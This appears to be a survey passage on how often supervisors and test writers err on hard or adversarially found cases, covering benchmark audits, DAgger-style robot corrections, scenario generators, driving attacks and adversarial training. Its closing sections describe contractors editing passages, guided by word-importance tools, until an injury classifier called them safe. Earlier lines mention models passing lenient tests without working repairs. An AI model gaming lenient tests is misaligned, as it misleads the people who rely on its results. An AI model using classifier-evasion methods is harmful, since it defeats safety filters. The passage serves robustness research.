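There are probably still fewer unfair tests among those 362, because a test that a model regularly passes is unlikely to be rejecting correct solutions. The main exception is when the model has seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from later versions of the software.

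Tests can also accept a repair that doesn't work. In 9.4 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was inadequate tests. These errors become rarer when developers select tasks that models fail, because a model that exploits a lenient test passes.

HLE-Verified does allow a comparison between failures and successes, because the experts checked questions whether or not models had failed them. GPT-5.2's scores imply that questions whose wording or answer was changed made up about 34 percent of its original failures but only 11 percent of its successes, so faults were about three times as common among the failures.

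The scores also suggest why wrong answers end up in these sets. Question writers may make more mistakes on difficult questions, or a fairly ordinary question may look difficult only because its reference answer is wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 52 percent on the changed questions after they were corrected, and it must have scored about 40 percent on the unchanged ones. The corrected questions were, if anything, easier than the rest, which suggests that many of them got through the original filter because of their faults. This evidence is limited because Zhai and colleagues used disagreement with models to flag suspect questions, and models also proposed some of the repairs, so the revised answers may lean toward what models tend to say.

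A model can match the reference answer to a faulty question, for example when the question omits an assumption and the model happens to assume the same thing as the author. Ansari and colleagues also had experts check all 50 questions of CMT-Benchmark, a set on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, regardless of how the model had answered. Thirty needed repair or removal. GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the original reference answer at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50, so at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions were among those it had "solved", and an audit of only its failures would have missed them.

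### Adversarial NLI

These are all test sets, so a wrong answer distorts a score but changes the model only if somebody trains on it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to collect training data. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to invent a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. If the model did misclassify it, two other people judged the statement, and a third joined them if they disagreed.

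Over three rounds of collection, writers fooled the models with 18.5 percent of their statements, but the verifiers upheld the writer's label in only about half of those cases, or 9.5 percent of all statements.

The share of apparent failures that verifiers rejected grew as the models improved. In the first round, against BERT, 29.7 percent of the statements fooled the model and 18.3 percent survived verification, so the verifiers rejected 38 percent of the apparent failures. In the second round, against the stronger RoBERTa, 16.6 percent fooled the model and 8.1 percent survived, a rejection rate of 51 percent. The rate was also 51 percent in the third round, which used more varied passages. The increase came from a drop in genuine failures, not from more careless writing. Genuine failures fell by more than half, while rejected statements fell only slightly, from about 11 to 9 in every hundred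 written.

A rejection doesn't prove that the writer was wrong. The verifiers could also have been wrong, and some statements were probably ambiguous, as Bartolo and colleagues found with their reading questions. But without verification, a developer would have trained on twice as many "failures", half of them with labels that other people would not confirm.

The verifiers checked only the statements that fooled the model, so any mistake the writer and the model shared could enter the training set unchecked.

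## What happens when people must correct a robot in states they would never reach themselves?

A robot that has learned a task from a person's demonstrations eventually makes a small mistake. The mistake puts it somewhere the person never went, where it is likely to make a bigger one. The robot's own mistakes therefore produce hard cases without any adversary, and the person must correct it in states they would never have reached themselves. For example, someone who has always driven in the middle of the road must say how to steer out of a ditch.

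### DAgger

Behavior cloning, which trains the learner to copy demonstrations, has trouble with long tasks because each mistake can lead to a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where the learner's usual error rate no longer holds. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a learner with an error rate of ε in the states its expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 100 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the one we would expect if the rate stayed the same. A milder example is a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it errs 1 percent of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to rely on its own predictions.

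The same paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to deal with this problem. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then performs the task by itself while the system records every state the learner passes through. The expert labels each state with the action the learner should have taken. The system adds the labels to the old data and retrains the learner on everything, and the learner performs the task again. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own behavior leads to, including the ditch.

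With DAgger, the extra loss from the learner's mistakes grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the error rate on the states collected during training, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the improvement is large. But u can be as large as T when a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, and the guarantee is then no better than behavior cloning's.

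In a racing game on a track floating in space, behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

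These results depend on an expert who knows the right action wherever the learner ends up. The planning program that labeled the Mario states could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly, so an odd position was no harder for it than a normal one. The person who labeled the kart's states had a fairly easy correction to give, steering back toward the middle of the track.

DAgger also keeps every state the learner visits, whether or not the learner and the expert disagree there. The proportion of wrong labels in the data therefore matches the expert's error rate in those states, whereas a search that keeps only disagreements raises that proportion. The expert's error rate could still be high for a person in an unfamiliar position.

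### Separating blocks on a table

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), Laskey, Chuck and colleagues had ten Berkeley students train a robot arm with both demonstrations and corrections. The students knew robotics but not these training methods. The robot had to push one block out of a cluster of four on a table until the block's center was at least 10 cm from the others. The arm could rotate at its base and move in or out, and a neural network chose its movements based on an overhead camera image.

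Each participant first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For one policy, they then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, trained with DAgger, they watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the partly trained robot, in two rounds with retraining in between, and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. Some participants gave the extra demonstrations first and others the corrections. The researchers tested each policy 30 times. DAgger was meant to improve on training from demonstrations alone, but its policies succeeded about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those trained only on demonstrations.

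To test whether the labels caused the problem, the researchers asked five of the participants to steer the arm through five more demonstrations each. The participants then labeled the same runs with the mouse, trying to match what they had just done. A perfect match would have given a correlation of 1, but the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation (movement in or out).

The participants had just steered the arm through the states in this test, so the states were familiar to them. But when labeling the video, they had to imagine how the arm would have responded, whereas with a controller they could see its response and adjust. Labeling after the fact therefore loses information even in familiar states. The test doesn't measure how much worse the labels get when the robot is stuck behind the blocks, because there the participants had no earlier action of their own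 to match.

### Wrong labels, hard recoveries and irrelevant states

Wrong labels are only one possible reason for the 20-point gap. The right recovery actions may have been harder to learn, or the robot may have spent much of its time in states that had little to do with the task. Laskey and colleagues looked at these possibilities in simpler settings, where a program that made no errors could act as the supervisor.

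They began with simulated robots that had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding penalty squares. The supervisor computed the best move for every square. With a simple linear learner, DAgger did better than learning from demonstrations, as in earlier work. With a more flexible learner, a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, the two methods reached the supervisor's performance at the same rate. When the researchers made 30 percent of the labels random, both methods needed more data but still converged.

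The learner can recover from this kind of noise because the wrong labels are spread across four wrong moves, so the correct move still appears far more often than any one of them. People's mistakes may not be spread out like this, and a correlation won't reveal all of them. For example, a participant who always indicated half the right rotation would get a perfect correlation of 1.

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) looked for such consistent errors in driving. In the study, 34 people used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car while watching twelve recorded drives toward an orange ball. A path-planning program computed the right steering at each moment. The researchers trained a network to infer each person's correcting style, such as reacting late or turning the wheel too far, and to adjust the labels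 to fit. This improved the labels by 63 percent, measured against the planner's answers. The inferred styles also correlated with the participants' measured tendencies, so part of the error was systematic. Some of the remaining difference from the planner may not be error, since there is often more than one reasonable way to steer around an obstacle. The method needs practice drives with known answers, and a planner can provide those answers for a simple driving course but not for every task.

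Even perfect labels can be hard to learn from. In another of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, a robot has to reach a target, and it becomes four times as heavy in a region beyond the target. The supervisor applies the right force in both regions, but the learner can use only one linear rule. Demonstrations never enter the heavy region, and a learner trained on them matches the supervisor. With DAgger, the partly trained robot strays into the heavy region and gets correct labels there. It must then fit one rule to two incompatible sets of labels, and it never matches the supervisor.

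The same difficulty may have arisen with the real robot arm. Policies trained partly on corrections predicted held-out labels from their own datasets less accurately than those trained on demonstrations, with an average translation error of 3.4 mm compared with 2.1 mm. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the corrective movements were more complex. But inconsistent labels would also increase the error, because a policy can't reliably predict a label that the person might not have given twice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

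The labels can also be correct and easy to learn but concern the wrong part of the task. Laskey and colleagues describe a racing car that turns onto a muddy side road by mistake. The supervisor labels the turn as wrong once, at the fork, and then provides many labels for driving well on mud. A learner that matches all the mud labels will have a low average error but may keep taking the muddy road.

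They turn this idea into a theorem with a small decision tree. A robot makes three moves, each to the left or right, and the learner can adopt only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The supervisor labels the first branch "left". A robot that tries to go left there slips to the right with probability, say, one in four, while a robot that tries to go right always succeeds. The two remaining moves should both be left on the left side of the tree and both be right on the right side. "Always left" disagrees with the supervisor twice in each run that slips, or 0.5 times per run on average. "Always right" disagrees once in every run, at the first branch, so "always left" is the better policy.

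The learner adopts whichever direction is more common in its data. A demonstration contains three lefts if the robot doesn't slip, and one left and two rights if it does. The average is 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, so a learner trained on enough demonstrations settles on "always left". But suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the robot slipped. The data contain more rights than lefts, so the learner adopts "always right". Every later run goes down the right side of the tree, where the supervisor correctly labels the three states left, right and right. More data never changes the policy, because rights keep outnumbering lefts two to one.

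This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states it has visited. On those states, "always right" is the better of the two. The theorem proves that this failure can happen, but with these numbers it is rare unless DAgger starts with very little data. Its probability is one in four after one demonstration, one in 256 after four, and less than one in two million after 20, the number each participant gave at the start of the robot study. A learner that could go left at the first branch and right afterward would also avoid the problem.

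### Letting the person steer

If people label badly when they can't see the effect of their corrections, one solution is to give them the controls. In *HG-DAgger* ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the robot act until the person watching decided it was in trouble. The person then took over, steered it back to safety and returned control. Only their actions during these takeovers became training labels.

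The original DAgger also let the expert take some of the actions, but at each step a weighted coin toss determined whether the robot carried out the expert's action or its own. To a human driver, this feels like a delay in the steering, and people tend to overcorrect when controls lag. Kelly and colleagues tested both methods on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the person had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's labels had got worse, but they did not measure label quality. With a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and behavior cloning had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that they had too little real-car data for firm conclusions.

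With human-gated control, the person has to notice trouble in time. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize danger and react to it. A driver who takes over too late may be unable to prevent a crash. If the person wrongly believes the robot is doing fine, they don't take over or provide a label, and the failure stays out of the data. A search for disagreements between the learner and supervisor similarly misses errors they share.

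*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the person in control throughout the demonstration but adds small random changes to each command, so the person has to keep correcting small deviations. To set the size of these changes, the system trains a first policy on a few ordinary demonstrations and measures how far the policy's actions differ from the person's in the same states. It then sets the variance of the changes in proportion to the average squared difference. The person thus practices recovering from errors roughly like those the trained robot will make.

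Four people used DART to teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per person, the resulting policies succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without disturbances. When the researchers doubled the variance of the disturbances, success fell to 72 percent, perhaps because the disturbances were too strong for the people to handle. The experiment had no DAgger condition, so it doesn't show whether DART or DAgger works better with human teachers. DART also covers only states close to the demonstrated path, so it gives little help to a robot that has made a large error, such as knocking over half the groceries.

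### Do recent studies check the corrections?

Researchers now use human-gated corrections to improve vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. There is good evidence that training on the robot's own mistakes helps. *DreamVLA* (2026) compared two sets of 800 training runs for a simulated humanoid robot. One set contained only ordinary expert runs, while the other included 600 runs from three rounds of DAgger. On one task, the robot never succeeded with the first set but succeeded 54 percent of the time with the second. On three other tasks, DAgger's advantage was between 6 and 18 points.

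Such comparisons judge the corrections by the policy they produce, so they don't show how good the individual actions were. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a study of clothes folding, treats the person who takes over as an expert by definition. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compares three devices for giving corrections by the performance of the resulting policies and the time people needed. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports how often people had to steer the robot in each round. As a check, *Pixel-UMI* (2026) collects only corrected runs that end in success, but a run can succeed despite clumsy moves.

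*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the corrections more closely. Its system blends the operator's command with the robot's own and gives the person more control when the two differ, when the robot is uncertain or when the person pushes hard. The study measured how smoothly control passed between person and robot and how closely the corrected movements resembled the training data, but neither measure shows whether a movement was right. With both blended control and HG-DAgger, policies improved less with corrections from 14 novices than with corrections from experts on the research team. This suggests that the quality of corrections matters, but the experts and novices used different controllers on the real robot, which may explain some of the difference.

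Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured the quality of people's corrections directly. Eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal after each action. By this estimate, a correcting action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps to go, on average, as the best action in the same state, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from the goal than it had started. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

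These participants had full control during a takeover and could see what the robot did, so the kind of poor feedback found in the mouse-labeling experiment can't explain their mistakes. By this measure, they were worse at rescuing a robot than at demonstrating the task.

However, the measure may be too harsh. If the reference policy grips an object from the left, someone who grips it from the right may score poorly even with a good plan. Moving away from the goal can also be useful for training. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) told operators to return the robot to a familiar position before continuing the task, and showed them a map of where its grippers had been in earlier demonstrations. Operators then don't have to improvise from an awkward position, and the robot learns to back off and try again. On tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger, this worked better than HG-DAgger-style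 corrections with the same amount of human data. Yet a measure based on the shortest route to the goal would count the retreat as lost progress if a perfect policy could have continued from the awkward position. Hu, Wu and colleagues recorded how much of the data was recoveries and how much was corrections, but did not score individual actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that the robot should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover. It keeps a separate estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus. Otherwise, the bonus would also raise the value of the states just before the takeover, and the robot would learn to repeat the behavior that made the person step in. As takeovers become rarer, the robot learns mostly from the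 task reward, so it can eventually outperform the person who corrected it.

This requires a reliable way to tell whether the robot has completed the task, which is easy when the task is to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. A two-armed robot with a pretrained model succeeded at this in 50 percent of attempts after training with Q-OIL, and never after the same training without the bonus. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans from a test tube in 70 percent of attempts with the bonus and 30 percent without it, based on ten attempts each.

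## How can a scenario generator tell a hard case from an impossible one?

When a robot gets into trouble through its own mistakes, it can often still recover, even if the person correcting it doesn't see how. A scenario that a program builds to make the robot fail may have no solution. If the program is rewarded only for the robot's failures, it can make success impossible, for example by walling in the goal of a maze or surrounding a car with other cars until a collision is unavoidable. These cases are invalid because no supervisor could give a correct demonstration.

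In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with a simulated hopping robot. Their generator pushed on the robot's joints while it learned to move. For the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers limited how hard the generator could push. Once they lifted the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

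Impossible cases can harm the learner as well as waste training time. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that when every action ends in a crash, all actions earn roughly the same large penalty, so the learner can't tell which are better. They warn that it may then drive too cautiously everywhere.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues changed what the generator is rewarded for. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), adds a second learner that attempts the same scenarios. The generator's reward is the regret, which is the second learner's score minus the first learner's:

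$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second learner}) - U(\text{learner})$$

The second learner trains to increase this difference and the first trains to reduce it. Suppose a learner scores between 0 and 1 on a maze, depending on whether it reaches the goal and how quickly. The table compares four mazes. Its last column shows the true regret, measured against the best score any policy could get.

| Maze | Best possible score | Second learner | Learner | PAIRED's regret | True regret |
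|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but by neither learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

PAIRED's generator chooses the first maze. It gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the second learner can't solve that maze either. A generator rewarded only for the learner's failure would choose the second or fourth maze, where the learner scores 0.

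The generator also gets no reward for the fourth maze, although its true regret is the highest of the four. PAIRED uses a second learner, still in training, in place of the best possible policy, so in effect a case counts as solvable only if that learner can already solve it. The same limit applies when a language model screens its own questions by trying to answer them. The problem may be temporary, since both learners improve and one of them may solve the maze later. But if the maze requires a skill that neither ever learns, the generator will never be rewarded for building it.

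In practice, each learner attempts a maze several times, and the generator receives the second learner's best score minus the first learner's average. One lucky success is enough to show that a maze is solvable, but two equally good learners can also produce regret. If each reaches the goal in half of its attempts, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the measured regret will be about 0.5.

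Because faster solutions score higher, regret is highest on the easiest maze that the second learner can solve and the first can't. The generator therefore tends to start with simple mazes and move on to harder ones as the first learner catches up. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained learners on mazes designed by a person. Learners trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and one called Maze in 18 percent. Learners trained with a generator rewarded only for their failures solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved Maze. Learners trained on random layouts solved neither.

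### Training failures

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED gives the learner the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and second learner jointly make their best response. But training may never reach that equilibrium, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how training goes wrong. In the paper's maze environment, the generator has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. It often settles too early on a narrow range of designs, and in one experiment its mazes became emptier as training continued.

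The failure was worse in a car-racing game, where the generator designs a track by placing 12 control points. Early on, it found tracks that the second learner could drive and the first could not, and the first never caught up. After five million steps, the first learner still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the second found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The gap kept the generator's reward high, so there was no incentive to design different tracks. The regret correctly showed that the tracks were solvable, but the first learner was not learning from them.

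Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. They gave the generator and both learners a bonus for varied choices, and they had the first learner imitate the second, so that the reference solver also supplied demonstrations. On 12 test mazes, the average success rate was 24 percent with the original PAIRED, 45 percent with the bonus, 18 percent with imitation and 59 percent with both. Robust PLR, a rival method with no second learner, reached 64 percent. It generates mazes at random and replays those on which the learner earned more reward than it had predicted.

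### Looking for a way out of a crash

Driving researchers can check a scenario more directly by giving it to another driver. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) adjusted the paths of other cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, until the learner crashed. A rule-based expert program with full access to the simulator's data then drove the same scenario. If it got through safely, the researchers used its driving as a demonstration for the learner. Otherwise, they dropped the scenario. With four other cars, they found about 20 percent of the scenarios unsolvable.

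This shows only that the expert failed. The same program collided on 3.7 percent of a separate set of routes through busy intersections, so a better driver might have solved some of the discarded scenarios.

The researchers collected about 300 crashes that the expert could avoid, set aside a fifth for testing, and trained the learner further on the rest along with ordinary driving data. They had chosen scenarios in which the learner crashed, so its crash rate on the test set started at 100 percent. After training, it fell to 29 percent. Part of this improvement came from driving differently in any way, because the other cars followed fixed paths. Even more training on ordinary data alone reduced the rate to 57 percent. The intersection routes are a better test because the researchers had not tailored them to this learner. On those routes, the collision rate fell from 17.5 to 8.1 percent with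 the new scenarios, but rose slightly to 19.5 percent with ordinary data alone. Hard cases with expert demonstrations clearly helped, but we can't tell how much the solvability filter contributed, because the study did not train a learner on unfiltered crashes.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, search for an escape path instead of relying on an expert driver. Their method, STRIVE, starts with recorded traffic and uses a model of normal vehicle movement to find a plausible crash. It then keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that would have saved the car being tested. If it finds none, the researchers discard the scenario. STRIVE found an escape path in 87 percent of the crashes it had caused for a rule-based driving program. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have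 an escape path, often because the following vehicle was at fault.

This search uses the other vehicles' future movements, so it may find an escape that no driver would have had a reason to take at the time. An escape may also be beyond the learner's abilities. The rule-based program could not change lanes, and in most of the head-on and rear crashes that passed the filter, it crashed with every parameter setting the researchers tried.

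Adding the hard scenarios when tuning this program reduced its collision rate on other hard scenarios from 68.6 to 51.4 percent, but raised its rate in regular traffic from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Rempe and colleagues then gave it a second group of settings for dangerous situations and trained a component to switch between the two groups. This kept the rate in regular traffic at 4.6 percent and reduced the rate on hard scenarios to 54.3 percent. So even solvable cases can worsen ordinary driving if the learner has to handle both kinds of driving with the same settings.

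### Keeping the generator within limits

With KING and STRIVE, the generator causes a crash first and a filter checks it afterward. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, try to keep the generator from creating impossible situations at all. They estimate the car's largest feasible region, the set of states from which at least one policy can keep the car safe. For a state s, they define

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t} h(s_t)$$

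Here h is −1 when the car is more than a set distance from every other vehicle, and positive when it is closer. The maximum is the value of h at the most dangerous moment of a drive, and the minimum is that value under the policy π that makes this moment as safe as possible. Some policy stays safe throughout if and only if V(s) is zero or less.

A neural network estimates V from recorded safe and unsafe drives. The attacking vehicle earns its usual reward only while the car is inside the feasible region and not about to leave it. Otherwise, the attacker is trained to reduce the danger.

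Chen and colleagues tested this with a strong driving program at simulated intersections in two towns. In the first town, the program crashed 37.5 percent of the time against an attacker with no feasibility limit, 11.25 percent against one given a fixed penalty for leaving the region, and 5 percent with FREA. Their version of KING, without its expert filter, caused crashes 76.7 percent of the time. FREA still produced more near misses than normal traffic, so its attacker was not harmless.

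However, the infeasible ratio, which tracks how often the car ends up outside the region, fell much less in that town, from 35.6 to 31.1 percent. In the second town it fell from 51.2 to 27.2 percent. A car can leave the region without crashing, because h becomes positive when another vehicle gets too close. The boundary is also uncertain. It shifted with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to limited data. If the estimated region is too large, impossible scenarios get through, and if it is too small, the generator avoids useful hard ones. The team used FREA only to test driving programs, so these results don't show whether training on its scenarios would improve a learner.

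*SaFeR* (2026) also estimates the feasible region from recorded data, and uses it to restrict which movements a traffic model can choose for the attacking vehicle. Mei and colleagues retrain the generator itself, using the results of an expert, a rule-based program that attempts the scenarios. The generator learns from pairs of better and worse examples to produce dangerous scenarios that the program can survive. Another model predicts the learner's chance of success in each scenario, so that training can focus on its current weaknesses. The full system needed up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than earlier methods and reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic. Mei and colleagues define a scenario as solvable if any possible policy can get through it safely, but their training data depend on what one program could do, so the system, like PAIRED, can avoid cases that only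 a better solver could handle.

Even when every case has a safe demonstration, the benefit depends on the learner. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned recorded drives into realistic near-crashes and added demonstrations of how to avoid them. Two driving systems became better at planning a path through such scenes, but one of them, UniAD, improved only modestly when it had to drive and deal with the consequences of its own actions.

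### Experts that know too much

The expert in KING could solve difficult scenarios partly because it used information hidden from the learner to predict the other cars' movements. This can produce a safe demonstration that the learner doesn't have enough information to copy.

Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van. The expert gets the child's position from the simulator and brakes. The learner's camera shows only the van, so the scene looks the same as one with no child, where the expert drives past at full speed. Write o for what the learner observes and s for the full state. With unlimited demonstrations, a learner that copies the expert's actions as closely as possible ends up with

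$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

The learner's probability of taking an action is the average of the expert's probabilities over all the states that look the same to the learner. If one van in 50 has a child behind it, the learner brakes at 2 percent of vans, regardless of where the children are. A sensible driver with the same view would slow down a little at every van, but the expert never demonstrates this because it always knows whether a child is there.

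If an adversarial search fills the training set with vans that do hide a child, the learner may make the opposite mistake and start braking hard for every parked van. Asking the expert to label more of the states the learner reaches, as DAgger does, would not solve the problem, because those labels would depend on the same hidden information.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested a driving expert that works with less information. The modified expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. Its own driving score stayed the same, but the same learner, trained on the same amount of data, improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometers. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. On routes of about 150 meters, where the learner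 already did well, its score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. *LEAD* changed the expert in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding road users the learner couldn't see.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote their expert's rules by hand. *RAIL* (2026) instead trains teachers whose behavior the learner can follow from its own, more limited observations. Such a teacher could also provide a stricter solvability check, because it would fail in scenarios that can be escaped only with information the learner can't observe. The filters in KING and STRIVE let those scenarios through.

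### When every label is right

Adversarial training can make a robot worse even if every case is solvable and every label is correct. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a wheeled robot that follows a person. One neural network recognizes hand gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following, and another steers using laser measurements of the distance to nearby objects. Their theory assumes that the labels on altered inputs never conflict with those on ordinary inputs, so supervisor error can't explain the failures it predicts.

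One version of the gesture network had ordinary training. Two others were trained on images with each pixel altered by up to one or two brightness steps, respectively, on a 256-level scale. People can't see either change. Over seven test scenarios, the ordinary and one-step versions each misread two gestures, while the two-step version misread 18.

The researchers also required the steering network never to drive forward when the laser showed something within 20 cm. They trained versions with a mathematical guarantee that this rule would hold over whole sets of possible laser readings. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the guaranteed versions completed five, four and none as the rule became stricter. But an attacker who altered the laser readings could make the ordinary network drive toward a large object 10 cm away.

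Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error by where they occur. A transient error is an isolated mistake surrounded by correct answers, and a conditional error is a higher error rate in one region of inputs. A systematic error means that the network is wrong on every input, not that a supervisor repeats a mistake. The gesture errors were transient and spread across all the scenarios, while the steering errors were conditional. The two milder guaranteed versions failed only while moving forward, close to the situations where the rule forbids moving forward. Training had protected the robot in the specified situations but made its behavior worse just outside them.

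Some of the same researchers later tested whether newer methods prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy. For *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 models, including larger networks and newer designs. In simulated driving, normally trained networks still performed best overall, and no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. The researchers conclude that this loss still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

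Their gesture results are more encouraging than that conclusion. The largest network, trained with strong attacks and a newer method, correctly classified 89 percent of ordinary test images and 90 percent of attacked validation images. The most accurate network with ordinary training scored 94 percent on the test images but less than 1 percent under attack.

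## How often do human raters misjudge hard language model outputs, and does training exploit it?

Most of what a language model writes can't be tested the way a driving simulator tests whether a car crashed, so the label is whatever a person decides after reading the text. The injury classifier for fan fiction is the closest example of adversarial training that depends on such labels throughout, and its developers recorded how often their labelers disagreed.

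### Passages written to fool a classifier

Ziegler and colleagues searched for the classifier's failures in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote their own passages. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted as safe. In the third, contractors edited a passage that described an injury until the classifier accepted it. The web page they used highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's injury score. When they clicked on a word, the page listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

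More than 100 people labeled passages, although 25 of them supplied over 95 percent of the labels. Their written definition required the last sentence to introduce a new injury or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed, and the injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Labelers first had to match the researchers' answers on ten passages, and the researchers audited some of their later work.

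In the training set, 89 percent of passages got only one label. In the test sets, two people labeled every passage, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The two labelers disagreed on 0.39 percent of ordinary passages and 10.2 percent of adversarial ones. If each labeler independently makes mistakes at a rate e, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the passages, so these figures imply error rates of about 0.2 and 5 percent. The true rates are higher if the labelers tended to make mistakes on the same passages.

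The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder the adversarial passages were to judge. Only 2.4 percent of ordinary passages described an injury, compared with 84 percent of the adversarial test passages, and labelers can easily agree about a passage that clearly involves no injury. The ordinary set had one disagreement for every six passages that described an injury, so labelers may have found ordinary injuries hard to judge as well.

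The passages submitted for training are a second sign of trouble. Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed described an injury, but labelers found an injury in just 46 percent of those from the first round and 62 percent of those from the third. In Adversarial NLI, verifiers likewise upheld about half of the apparent failures. Labelers may have marked some of the contractors' other passages "unsure". The test labels don't show how often labelers were unsure, because a misunderstanding with the labeling company left that option off the form. Labelers had to choose yes or no, so they answered yes to many borderline passages.

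### Why the search ended up at the borderline

Most of the contractors' passages were borderline. In one, a woman slits somebody's throat with difficulty, and a companion says she made it look hard. She answers that the companion had made it look so easy the day before that she decided to try it. Strictly speaking, this last sentence reveals that somebody else's throat was cut the previous day.

dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective that Ziegler published under that username, traces this to the contractors' instructions. They had to get the injury score as low as possible while the passage still described an injury, so they pushed each passage as close to the border as they could. Removing the evidence of an injury makes a passage harder for the classifier and the labeler alike. The search therefore moved toward cases that the labelers were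 poorly equipped to judge, although injuries had seemed an easy thing to recognize.

The classifier still failed on plenty of clear cases. After about 40 minutes with the same editing tools, one of the researchers produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury. A developer who looked only at the contractors' submissions might have concluded that the remaining failures were all ambiguous.

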